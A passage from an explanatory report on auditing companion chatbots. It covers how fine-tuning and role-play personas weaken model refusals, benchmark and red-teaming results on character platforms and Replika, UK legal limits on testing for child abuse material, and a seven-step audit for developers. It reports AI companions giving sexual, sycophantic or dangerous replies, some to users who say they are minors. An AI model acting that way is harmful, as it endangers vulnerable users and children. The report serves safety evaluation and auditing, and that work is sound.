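| 6–7 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The chance of failure per turn rose early in the dialogue and then fell, so most of the increase in failures with length came from having more turns in which to fail. The later fall is partly due to selection, since failures tended to come earlier with weaker models and in harder scenarios. The table also covers only seven turns, which is very short for a companion chat, so it doesn't show what happens after hundreds.

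The first reply was unsafe in 4.6% of seven-turn dialogues but 9.8% of one-turn dialogues. The simulated user may have pushed harder when it had only one message. The rates therefore don't estimate how often a companion would fail in ordinary use. The researchers also chose the user model that drew out the most failures and excluded dialogues that its safety filter had cut short, which may have been some of the worst.

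A simulated user also complicates tests of inheritance because it responds to what the character says, so two models soon end up in different conversations. The auditor can reduce this problem by replaying the same conversation openings to every model and comparing only the next reply. *CompanionSafe* already cuts failed dialogues just before the first unsafe reply to train a filter, and the same cut would produce suitable openings. But some of the earlier replies would come from a model other than the one being tested, so this test should only supplement free conversations.

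For users who say they are minors, the clearest test is a pair of conversations that differ only in the user's age. The user mentions being 35 in one and 14 in the other, and the auditor checks whether the character drops any romance with the 14-year-old. Some versions should reveal the age late in the chat or only through hints such as homework, because a model may respond to an explicit statement but not to a hint. The test should stop at the first romantic reply to the younger user, because that reply is already a failure.

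### How severe the replies are

A refusal rate does not measure how extreme a model's replies are when it complies. For hate speech, Fraser and colleagues measured this with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. After Mistral was trained on Dolly, the average and maximum toxicity of the replies that complied rose, and the scores were more spread out. The average was only about 0.3 out of 1, but some replies were highly toxic. Llama complied more often after the same training, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less.

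The two models therefore deteriorated in different ways, which an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed. However, Fraser and colleagues scored only one fine-tuned copy of each model.

A toxicity score would also work badly for sexual content, because an affectionate explicit reply may contain nothing toxic. A companion audit needs its own scale, such as one that runs from no sexual content through flirtation and suggestive remarks to explicit description. Reporting the share of replies at each level is better than an average, which can hide a few extreme replies among many mild ones.

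### Variation between runs

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data with different random seeds produce slightly different models, because the seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Replies also vary if the product chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values allow less probable ones.

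Fraser and colleagues measured variation from random sampling and from the training seed by testing 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. In the most extreme case, five copies of Llama, trained for four passes over the Dolly dataset with only the seed changed, had harmfulness scores from 73% to 82%. Random sampling of replies alone would typically produce a range of less than five points across five runs of that size. The training seed probably mattered too, although the widest of many ranges is more likely to be large by chance.

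The odds at 82% are about 1.7 times the odds at 73%. Effects as large as those in the crossed example, which were factors of about four and ten, would stand out against variation of that size, but a factor of 1.5 would not.

The spread also changed with the model and the settings. Repeated tests of the same model varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature increased Llama's average harmfulness but made no clear difference to Mistral's, so an auditor should test at the product's real temperature. Further passes through the data either increased harmfulness or left it at the same raised level, so models should be compared after the same amount of training.

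Testing one fine-tuned copy more thoroughly cannot replace training several. Suppose results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling error with 440 requests has a standard deviation of 2. One run then has a total standard error of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points. Testing that run with 2,200 requests lowers this only to 3.1. Testing five runs with 440 requests each uses the same number of replies but lowers the standard error of their average to 1.6.

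### How many conversations are enough

When a test finds no failures, the result still leaves room for a low failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a model has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is 1% for 300 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the model fails once, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

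The trials must be independent, and ten replies from one chat are not. If the replies in each chat tended to be all safe or all unsafe, 3,000 replies from 300 chats would count as only 300 trials. The safest approach is to count each chat as one trial.

The limit also depends on how reliably the human or automated judge catches failures. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit for the same 3,000 trials rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Fraser and colleagues' automated judge had an agreement score with human labels of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the one in *CompanionSafe* scored 0.95. Those scores cover each test's own kinds of harm, so a companion developer should check the judge against human labels of its own chats.

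Repeating a test until the model passes makes the result less reliable. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires no failures in 3,000 trials. If a developer makes ten small changes that do not affect the failure rate, and reruns the full test after each, the model has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Comparing models can require fewer conversations than ruling out rare failures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 4%, a tester needs about 420 conversations per model. For rates of 9% and 30%, about 50 are enough. The companion data in the crossed example therefore make the difference between the starting models easier to detect as well as more harmful. These estimates don't account for variation between seeds.

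### Looking inside the model

Someone with the weights can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Both versions should be run on identical text, because different text would itself change the activations.

One way to interpret the change is to use a persona vector v, a direction in the activations for a character trait such as flirtatiousness. The researcher finds it much as Cheung and Yang found their warmth direction, by subtracting the starting model's average activations when told to avoid the trait from its average when told to show it. If a_before and a_after are the average activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning, the shift towards the trait is

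(a_after − a_before) · v / ‖v‖.

If a trait shifts a lot after companion training but only a little after neutral training, this suggests that the companion data introduced it. If neutral training causes the same shift, the content of the companion data probably doesn't explain it.

The numbering of internal features differs between unrelated starting models, so each model needs its own vector. Dividing each shift by ‖v‖ again makes the shifts easier to compare, because it expresses each one as a fraction of the distance between replies with the trait and replies without it.

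Internal measurements can distinguish models that give the same replies. Cao and colleagues found that activations still separated harmful from harmless requests after refusals had weakened. If a model shows this pattern, the developer might only need to restore the refusals, without teaching the model again what is harmful.

These measurements can also detect small changes. A short test is very likely to miss a behaviour that appears once in 3,000 chats, but the shift can be measured in every message, so a general drift towards the trait may show up much sooner.

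A shift alone does not show that the trait will appear in replies, because the vector might represent an informal tone that happened to accompany flirtation in the examples. To check, researchers can add or subtract the vector while the model writes and see whether only flirtation changes. They should also test whether the vector works in the model they are studying.

LoRA allows a more direct experiment. The fine-tuned model uses W + BA, where W is the starting model's weights and BA is the change made by fine-tuning. A researcher can use W + αBA instead and increase α gradually from 0, which gives the starting model, to 1, which gives the companion. The researcher can also apply the change to only some layers. These tests show which part of the fine-tuning causes the behaviour, but finding out what would have happened with another starting model requires training another model.

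### Legal limits on testing for child sexual abuse material

Developers can test for most harmful behaviour by asking a model for it, but asking for child sexual abuse material may be a crime, even when the aim is to prevent it. In the UK, companies that test whether a model can produce such material are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", according to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The same applies to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Developers therefore cannot easily confirm that their safeguards against this material work.

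The UK has since created a legal basis for authorised testing in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The testing provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. It covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, and investigations of whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose.

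The Secretary of State has to authorise each tester under the section, and can do so only after Parliament has approved the regulations. The government does not appear to have made the regulations yet, so a companion developer should not assume it can rely on the defence.

Authorisation is likely to come with strict rules. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. A minister promised "rigorous oversight" of testing in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government said in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, its announcement of the plan, that ministers could choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. A small companion company might find it easier to work with an authorised organisation than to become one.

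The defence matters for text chatbots as well as image generators because the offences it can cover include publishing obscene material, sending indecent messages over a public network and possessing advice on abusing children. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) said the wider testing power would cover, for example, advice on grooming techniques.

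The Act also contains a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

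Provenance could still matter to a companion company that offers image generation. A person charged with possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they can prove they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A company that downloads an image model shared by a stranger would therefore have good reason to investigate and record its origin.

A developer without authorisation can still test lawful behaviour that should prevent the harm. The paired conversations about age are one example, provided they contain no sexual request and stop at the first romantic reply. The developer can also test whether a character recognises from an ordinary chat about school that the user is a child. With access to the weights, the developer can look for that recognition in the model's activations as it processes the message, before it generates a reply. None of these tests measures whether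 a model could produce illegal material, and developers should not experiment on their own to find out. A UK authorisation would not protect tests that break another country's law, so a company working in several countries needs legal advice in each.

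## Evidence from companion products in use

Most researchers who study live companion products can only send messages and read the replies. Their results occasionally narrow down where a behaviour came from.

### Sixteen character platforms

Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 popular services where users publish characters for others to chat with, including Character.AI, Chub AI and JanitorAI. They left out Replika because it gives each user a single private companion. They presented their paper, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer-security conference.

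On each platform, the team chose 100 popular characters and 100 random ones from the default listing. Each character got 50 questions, so each group of 100 covered the full set of 5,000. In total, the team put 160,000 questions to 3,200 characters. It started a new chat for each question and asked the question twice in a row, because some characters open with a fixed message and some platforms cut long answers short. It counted the two answers as one.

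The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public safety test with 16 categories, including toxic content, fraud and adult content. Wei and colleagues used its 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions, which are harder than the rest, so the results are not an estimate of how often ordinary chats produce unsafe replies.

The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average. Ten general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 17.7%. Rates ranged from just under 39% to 80% across the platforms, and no general model reached 25%.

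An automated judge, MD-Judge, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. When the team checked it against 500 hand-labelled answers, the judge had flagged 88.4% of the unsafe ones, and 85.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Together with its overall accuracy of 85.2%, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 19% of safe answers. Errors at that rate can't explain the gap, because the judge would have had to wrongly flag about 60% of the platforms' safe answers for their true unsafe rate to be only 17.7%. The general models' result is less certain, because false alarms could account for most of it.

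The team did not count unsafe answers to the adult-content questions from characters meant to produce adult content. Five platforms allow such content for every character, two allow it for none, and the other nine label characters individually. The exclusion affected one of the 16 categories and changed the overall results little. Characters not meant to produce adult content still failed 46% of the adult-content questions on average.

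### Why fine-tuning cannot take all the blame

Wei and colleagues suggest that training, fine-tuning or prompts for role-play may have weakened the platforms' safeguards. Controlled role-play experiments make this plausible for fine-tuning, but the comparison with ten general models does not isolate the cause. Those models were not the platforms' own starting models, played no character, and had none of the platforms' hidden prompts or filters.

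A platform may have started from a model with weak safeguards. Chub AI told Australia's regulator that all its models in September 2025 were community fine-tunes, and it had the fifth-highest unsafe rate of the 16 platforms. Character.AI, which had far fewer community models, had the third-lowest. This ranking is consistent with a difference in starting models, but the two services also differ in their characters and their rules on adult content.

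Safety also depends on the persona. Characters described as cruel, vain or corrupt had unsafe-answer rates about 13 percentage points above their platform's average, while humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones were about 10 points below. Because these comparisons are within platforms, differences between companies' models cannot explain them, although some platforms may run several models. Even a humble character on an average platform would give about 55% unsafe answers, so nasty characters account for only part of the gap. Playing any character may account for more of it, but the team did not test the platforms' models without one.

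Characters labelled for adult content had higher overall unsafe rates on all nine platforms that label characters individually, and the difference was statistically significant on five. A platform might run these characters on a different model, or their descriptions might change how the same model behaves. Popular characters were also less safe than randomly selected ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

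Refusals were rare on most platforms, but outright refusals also made up less than 10% of the safe answers from Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. A companion built on either model could therefore refuse rarely even if fine-tuning had not eroded its safety.

The team published the characters' descriptions, the questions and the answers, so outsiders could test part of the explanation by giving the descriptions to general models and asking the same questions. If the unsafe rate rose from 18% to nearly 65%, personas alone could explain the gap. If it barely changed, the platforms' models or hidden instructions would be more likely causes. Telling those two causes apart would require each platform's starting model and full prompts, which are mostly private.

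### General models in companion roles

*CompanionSafe*, from October 2026, comes close to that experiment, although it uses its own characters and does not test live products. Ten general models with no companion fine-tuning played the same characters. Their unsafe rates, averaged over four conversation lengths, ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. The choice of model could therefore greatly affect the safety of a product built with only a persona prompt.

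Qwen3-32B was also one of the general models in Wei and colleagues' study, where it was the third-safest of the ten. As a companion in *CompanionSafe*, it failed in 23.0% of one-turn conversations and 57.9% of seven-turn ones. These results show that a model can do well on direct questions and badly as a companion without further fine-tuning. They don't isolate the effect of the persona, because the two tests used different questions and judges, and in *CompanionSafe* a simulated user pressed for harmful replies.

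Some failures are specific to relationships. The table gives unsafe rates for the five safest models.

| Model | All 13 kinds of harm | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 11.5% | 28.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest overall but among the worst on infidelity. General safety training may have included little about infidelity. If a companion built on this model encouraged an affair, the developer's fine-tuning would not necessarily be the cause.

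### Simulated users on Replika

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the live Replika app with nine simulated users. Each had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or identified as an "incel" (a man who resents women for his lack of sexual success). Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages, and a clinical psychologist helped choose their descriptions. Each user had a paid account with Replika set as a boyfriend or girlfriend. They exchanged some neutral messages with it before going through scenarios of up to 15 turns.

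The study covered 1,674 message-and-reply pairs, which are sometimes wrongly described as dialogues. The judge marked 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. The rate was 48.6% in risky sexual role-play, where Replika sometimes continued violent scenes, and 2.1% in a scenario about sexual consent. The rate for each scenario is based on only nine conversations, one per simulated user.

The overall rate is also uncertain. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 pairs, but if about 15% of those pairs were harmful, a judge that labeled every pair safe would have agreed on about 85%. The large differences between scenarios are more convincing than the overall rate.

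Most of the harm came from replies that agreed with the user. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When the user announced a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. This pattern resembles the sycophancy that researchers produced by training models for warmth, but it could also have come from the starting model or from instructions to act as a devoted partner.

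Replika gave no harmful replies in a scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful in a scenario about compensating for eating. Training might explain the difference, but so might a separate safety layer. Replika says on its blog that messages on certain topics trigger prepared scripts. If suicide is one of those topics, the good result may come from the scripts rather than the model.

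Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and found 35.7% of replies harmful, more than twice Replika's rate. The products differ in their models, characters and filters, so the comparison does not show why the rates differ. Any subscriber could measure how much the romantic setting contributes by running the same scenarios with Replika set as a friend. Testing for inheritance would require Replika's starting model and training data, which the company has not released.

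### Explicit replies on FlowGPT

FlowGPT is a site where people share chatbots they customise with prompts. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, studied 376 of its chatbots labelled "NSFW" and 307 conversations that users had made public. Some of the chatbots produced explicit text without an erotic prompt from the user.

This is weaker evidence about the base model than PAGnol's pornographic reply to a greeting, because the model also receives the creator's prompt and the chatbot's opening message, and both can set up a sexual scene. The sample also favours sexual content, because the researchers searched for chatbots with that label and users chose which chats to publish. It therefore can't show how often an ordinary character would turn sexual.

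FlowGPT lets users choose from several language models, so a researcher could investigate where a chatbot's explicit behaviour comes from by sending it the same innocent messages and changing only the model. If every model responded with explicit text, the creator's prompt would be the likely cause, but if only one did, that model would be responsible for at least part of the behaviour. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The researcher would also need the model's development history to tell whether the behaviour came from pre-training or later training.

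### Replika's unwanted advances

Replika users have complained about unwanted sexual advances for years. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews dated September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they used software to select 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

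That is 2.3% of the negative reviews, but it is not the share of users who received advances. Most people never write a review, and the readers did not check the reviews that GPT-3.5 left unflagged. News coverage can also prompt complaints. The reviews are most useful for comparing the timing of complaints with the dates of changes to the app.

| Date | Change to Replika | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
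| 2017 | Launch | Already present |
| March 2020 | GPT-2 begins writing replies | Rise during the move to generative models |
| June 2020 | Early access to GPT-3 | Rise during the move to generative models |
| January 2021 | Use of GPT-3 ends around this time | – |
| August 2021 | Kuyda says an in-house, fine-tuned GPT-2 is in use | Possible further rise |
| September 2022 | Avatars can send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars | Surge |
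| December 2022 | Erotic selfies from male avatars | Peak, 2.97% of the month's reviews |
| Early 2023 | Company restricts erotic role-play | Sharp fall |

Eugenia Kuyda founded Replika. The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months earlier and its timeline suggests December 2022.

Complaints about Replika began before GPT-2 existed, so GPT-2 cannot explain all of them, but it could have made them more common. GPT-2 was strictly a base model, trained on web text, so it had no refusal behavior to lose. The timing of the complaints is weak evidence of GPT-2's effect because Replika's popularity and features were also changing.

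In the slides *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Fedorenko explains that the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twitter conversations. They then used a form of distillation, training the model on replies that GPT-3 had written for Replika users and keeping only those that users had upvoted.

Afsaneh Razi, who worked on the review study, blames this kind of training in Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, saying that companies are probably training on user data without screening out harmful interactions. Some users did want sexual replies. According to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, people came to the app for sexting and role-play.

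A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose users vote on a share v_s of sexual replies and a share v_o of other replies, and that u_s and u_o are the shares of those votes that are positive. Keeping only upvoted replies multiplies the odds that a training example is sexual by

(v_s · u_s) / (v_o · u_o).

Fedorenko's charts cover upvote shares from 65% to 85%. If u_o is 80% and users vote equally often on both kinds of reply, the odds grow by a factor of at most 1.25, even if every vote on a sexual reply is positive. If users vote three times as often on sexual replies, the limit is 3.75. One round of training on upvotes could therefore have a small or large effect, depending on voting rates that Replika has not published.

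The same method may explain why some reviewers said downvoting did nothing. A model trained only on upvoted replies does not learn to avoid the downvoted ones. Replika may have changed its method since 2021. Replika says on its blog that it uses both upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune the model.

**Commercial design.** About 13% of the 800 complaints concerned unwanted photos, and 12% concerned flirtation that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Some users described receiving a blurred sexual image followed by a prompt to pay. A language model can write a flirtatious message by itself, but the company has to build the blurred image and the payment screen. Complaints also peaked after the selfie features arrived, more than a year after Replika was known to be using its own GPT-2 model.

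*Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-Year Journey, the Loneliness Epidemic* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, reports Kuyda as saying that the company also programmed early models to "love-bomb" users, or shower them with affection, to make up for the models' limited intelligence. The summary is a weak source, and love-bombing need not be sexual, but the account fits the other evidence that the company chose its chatbots' behavior deliberately.

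Commercial design is therefore the best-supported cause of the photo and subscription complaints. The cause of the persistent sexual conversation is still unclear. Users reported it even when Replika was set as a friend or sibling, which suggests that the romantic setting was not the only cause. The fall in complaints after the company restricted erotic role-play shows that the company could suppress the behaviour, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a filter can suppress the behaviour whatever causes it.

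Company records could settle more of this, especially replies labelled by model version, the training chats, the votes, and any rules or scripts that started romantic conversations, but none of these are public. GPT-2's weights are public, so researchers could fine-tune the model on ordinary public conversations and count unprompted sexual replies. That would give a rough idea of what the base model contributed.

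### AI Dungeon's adventure stories

AI Dungeon, a story game rather than a companion, is an early example of the same kind of adaptation. The player types an action and a language model continues the story. The Utah company Latitude launched it in December 2019 on GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020.

In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring found that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude introduced a filter that angered many players. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI had required most GPT-3 customers, but not Latitude, to use its content filters. One player analysed 188,000 adventures from four days that April and found words suggesting explicit sexual content in 31%. The analysis doesn't show whether players or the model introduced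 the sexual content.

The game had also raised sexual themes unprompted. Wired reports that players complained about this on the GPT-2 version and that Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged the problem within days of the launch. GPT-3 therefore can't have been the original cause of the content problems, although Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) says they began with it.

The fine-tuning text is another possible source. In May 2021, *AuroraPurgatio*, by a pseudonymous critic of Latitude called Aurora, analysed a file recovered from the company's public code repository. The file contained 93 interactive stories that Latitude had selected from the web, and Aurora found graphic violence, sexual assault and sexual abuse of minors in them. Walton had confirmed on Twitter in December 2019 that the game's model was trained on this file, and had removed the file from the repository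 the next day.

Aurora also found that distinctive characters from the stories still appeared in the game in 2021, including in its GPT-3 versions, often in similar roles. This is good evidence that the stories influenced the game's output. It is weaker evidence that Latitude fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same file, because the stories were already on the web and might have been in GPT-3's pre-training data. Running the same prompts through the original GPT-3 would have helped to distinguish the effects of fine-tuning from those of pre-training.

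Even if the fine-tuning text influenced the game, it may not have been the main source of sexual content. The base models were trained on large amounts of web text, and many players asked for sexual stories. Aurora calls the fine-tuning the primary source but did not compare the game with a model trained on a cleaned version of that text.

Much of the necessary evidence for the GPT-2 version is public. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on the stories with the sexual scenes between adults and another on the stories without them, then compare the two models' replies to ordinary adventure prompts. They would have to take legal advice before handling the file, then remove everything sexual involving minors from both sets of stories before training. For the GPT-3 version, the model's weights and Latitude's later training records remain private.

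### CarynAI

CarynAI was a paid voice chatbot that imitated the influencer Caryn Marjorie, who launched it in May 2023 with the company Forever Voices. Press reports at the time said it combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with material from her YouTube videos. After it engaged in sexually explicit conversations, Marjorie said the developers had not programmed it to do so and that it seemed to have gone rogue.

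Even if her statement is accurate, the design could have caused the sexual replies by accident. A prompt that tells a model to be someone's girlfriend may encourage sexual replies without mentioning sex, and users may have steered the conversation further in that direction. Fine-tuning is a less likely explanation if the chatbot really ran on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not generally let customers fine-tune that model in 2023. The full prompt, the exact model and the conversations that turned explicit would probably show the cause, but neither company has published them.

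## What companion developers should audit

A company that runs a companion chatbot can see prompts, training data and model versions that outside researchers can't, or can ask its suppliers for them. eSafety's questioning of Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI shows how much checking these four companies did between July and September 2025.

### Safety practice at four services

The table gives the companies' own answers. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. "Unchecked" is the share of a service's models on which the company used no tool to detect new child sexual abuse material.

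| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed every model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User messages unchecked | none | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Outputs unchecked | none | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

Chub AI had no output checks on any of its models, although eSafety did not expect them on 11% of the models. It instead chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content, and had no way to find out whether they did. This approach relied on a tendency inherited from the base models, but Chub AI then fine-tuned more than half of the models itself, which could have changed that tendency.

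The three companies that trained on users' chats screened them differently. Character.AI said it screened the fine-tuning data for all its models with classifiers for child abuse material, self-harm and pornography. Chai said it removed harmful content before training and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic outputs. Nomi mentioned only a classifier for child abuse material and self-harm, so it may have left sexual chats in, perhaps deliberately.

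The outside partner that hosted one of Chai's models checked users' messages but not the model's replies, so it could not have caught a harmful reply to an innocent message.

eSafety gives conflicting figures for Nomi's self-harm checks, so neither is safe to use. The share of models with unchecked outputs is 17% in its text but 83% in its chart description.

Nomi said it held back models that failed its self-harm tests, while Chub AI made no changes based on red-teaming during the three months.

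### An audit in seven steps

Before it starts testing, a company should decide which results will stop a release. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result because it has already paid for the new model.

| Step | Evidence to keep | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lineage and licence | Exact version of every model, licences, saved copies of model cards | The origin stays unknown after testing, or a licence forbids the product |
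| 2. Starting model's documents and test results | Data summary, published scores, the company's own scores | They show a serious weakness that the company has no plan to fix |
| 3. Deliberately removed refusals | Uploader's statements, refusal rates of the model and its parent | Someone removed them and the company has not restored and tested them |
| 4. Training text | Source of each dataset, screening results, notes from human review | Any chats skipped screening, or any sexual material involves minors |
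| 5. Model before and after fine-tuning | Both sets of replies, with settings and random seeds | Harmful replies exceed the limit set in advance |
| 6. Full product | Results by character and chat length, with filters on and off | A character is romantic or sexual with a user who has said they are a child |
| 7. Monitoring | Model version for each reply, user reports, reviewed samples | Live failures exceed the rate found in testing (withdraw the update) |

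The lineage record should cover the model that writes the replies, any separate refusal model, the classifiers, and the models that wrote training dialogue. For downloaded weights, the company can record a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. It can't do this for a hosted model because it doesn't have the file, and the model's name may not identify the version. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex, the company's coding product, kept the July version under the same name. If the records leave a model's origin in doubt, the company can test it by comparing weights or replies. The licence check should include any acceptable-use policy, since sexual content might break that policy even where the licence allows commercial use.

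Documents about the starting model will probably contain little about sexual content. AIAL scores the training data summaries that developers publish under EU law, and its *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary 87 for transparency but only 66 for usefulness. Missing documents alone should not stop a release, because hardly any community model would pass, but the company then has to do more of its own testing.

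The company should also check whether anyone deliberately removed the model's refusals.

The company should compare the share of explicit replies in the training text before and after it selects chats by engagement, to see whether selection raises that share. It should record which model produced any generated dialogue, because screening individual replies can miss traits that pass between related models. If screening finds suspected child sexual abuse material, the company needs legal advice at once and should not save a copy as audit evidence. eSafety notes that US companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as they find it.

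In the fifth step, developers send the same conversations to the starting model and the fine-tuned one, and ideally to a control trained on neutral data. Han and Takahashi describe the next decision as whether to ship, withhold or patch the model. In their tests, eight relatives of a small Llama assistant averaged 4.9 points lower on safety than the assistant itself, or 3.1 points lower without the strict base model, which was one of the eight. A comparable group of Qwen models had no average loss.

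Han and Takahashi's patch is a small addition to the weights, calculated once from the original assistant and reused on its derivatives without retraining. It raised the Llama group's safety scores by about 8.5 points on average. With Qwen, safety gains came with a larger increase in needless refusals and a larger loss of general ability. A company that patches a companion therefore has to repeat the whole step, including tests of lawful requests that the character should answer.

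Memory can make a companion product behave differently from its model alone. Many companions store details from earlier chats and add them to later prompts, so an explicit exchange can resurface in an ordinary conversation days later. Testers should compare new accounts with accounts that have a long history. They should also mention being 14 in one chat and check that the product still treats them as a minor in the next. Tests need to cover every model a user can reach, including any that a partner hosts.

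User reports are a poor measure of safety after release. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography in the three months that eSafety examined, while Nomi received none. Character.AI has far more users and bans such content, so the gap is weak evidence of which product behaved better. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports about child abuse material came from "trusted flaggers", who have recognised expertise, rather than ordinary users. Companies should therefore review a random sample of unreported chats as well. Because companion chats are intimate, companies should tell users about the review, remove names from the chats and limit who can read them.

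### Retesting when the starting model changes

A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor in ways that matter for companion chatbots. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Luna reports a score of 0.904 on sexual content involving users under 18, compared with 0.984 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, the failure rate rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%. A companion company could easily have missed this, because GPT-5.6 Luna was the safest of the ten models in *CompanionSafe* and most customers would expect its successor to be at least as good.

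By contrast, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, another model from the same generation, applies age-appropriate limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A company therefore can't judge a model's safety by another model in the same family, or by a general description of the release as safer.

The developer ran these tests on its own models, and they show that a change of this size is possible between versions. They don't show how either Luna model would behave as a romantic character. About 125 test chats per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that large.

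A company should restart the audit from the first step whenever it changes the starting model, including when it adopts a new version from the same developer, switches from an assistant to a community fine-tune, or moves an existing LoRA file to different weights. Old results do not carry over even if the fine-tuning data stay the same, because the same role-play training weakened Llama's refusals much more than Gemma's. A company that uses a hosted model should pin the version where the supplier allows it and rerun a short set of conversations every week to catch unannounced changes. For a new filter or persona, repeating the full-product tests is usually enough.

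### A small adult-only service changes its model

In an invented example, an adults-only companion service has eight employees. Its characters run on an ageing open-weight assistant, fine-tuned on licensed romance dialogue and screened user chats. The company is considering replacing it with either a new assistant from a large developer or a popular role-play version of that new assistant, which a hobbyist posted under a pseudonym.

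The large developer has published a data summary and test scores. The hobbyist's model card lists the parent model and the training method but not the training data. A comparison of weights confirms the parent. Nothing so far rules out either candidate, but the companion developer will have to judge the hobbyist's version through testing because nobody can inspect its data.

The company fine-tunes both candidates on the same text with the same settings. It then runs 600 chats for each test in the full product, ending every age test at the first romantic reply.

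| Result | Current model | New assistant | Hobbyist's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic replies after the user says they are 14 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Dangerous requests answered | 4% | 5% | 19% |
| Lawful adult scenes refused | 3% | 22% | 2% |

The hobbyist's version is unsuitable because it gave 21 romantic replies to a 14-year-old, although paying users would probably like it best since it almost never refuses them. Even an adult-only service needs to test how a model responds to minors, because some children get past age checks.

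The table also shows a fault in the live product. The company shouldn't wait for the new model to fix it, so it adds a rule outside the model. If a user gives an age under 18, the chat closes and the account goes to an age check.

The new assistant is safe enough but refuses more than a fifth of the lawful scenes that customers pay for. The company adds examples of such scenes to the training data, along with refusals of dangerous requests, because the scenes alone can weaken the assistant's other refusals. After retraining, the assistant refuses 7% of lawful scenes and still answers 5% of dangerous requests.

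The chatbot gives one romantic reply in the new age tests, and the company stops the release again. The user had mentioned being 14 in an earlier chat, but the memory feature dropped that detail when it summarised the conversation. The company changes the rule to mark the account as well as close the chat. It then runs 1,000 new chats, many spread over several sessions, and finds no failures. That puts the true failure rate below about 0.3% for conversations like those in the test.

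The company first gives the new model to 5% of users and keeps the old one ready. If complaints or sampled failures rise, it can switch back the same day and still know which model wrote each reply.

### Who is answerable in law

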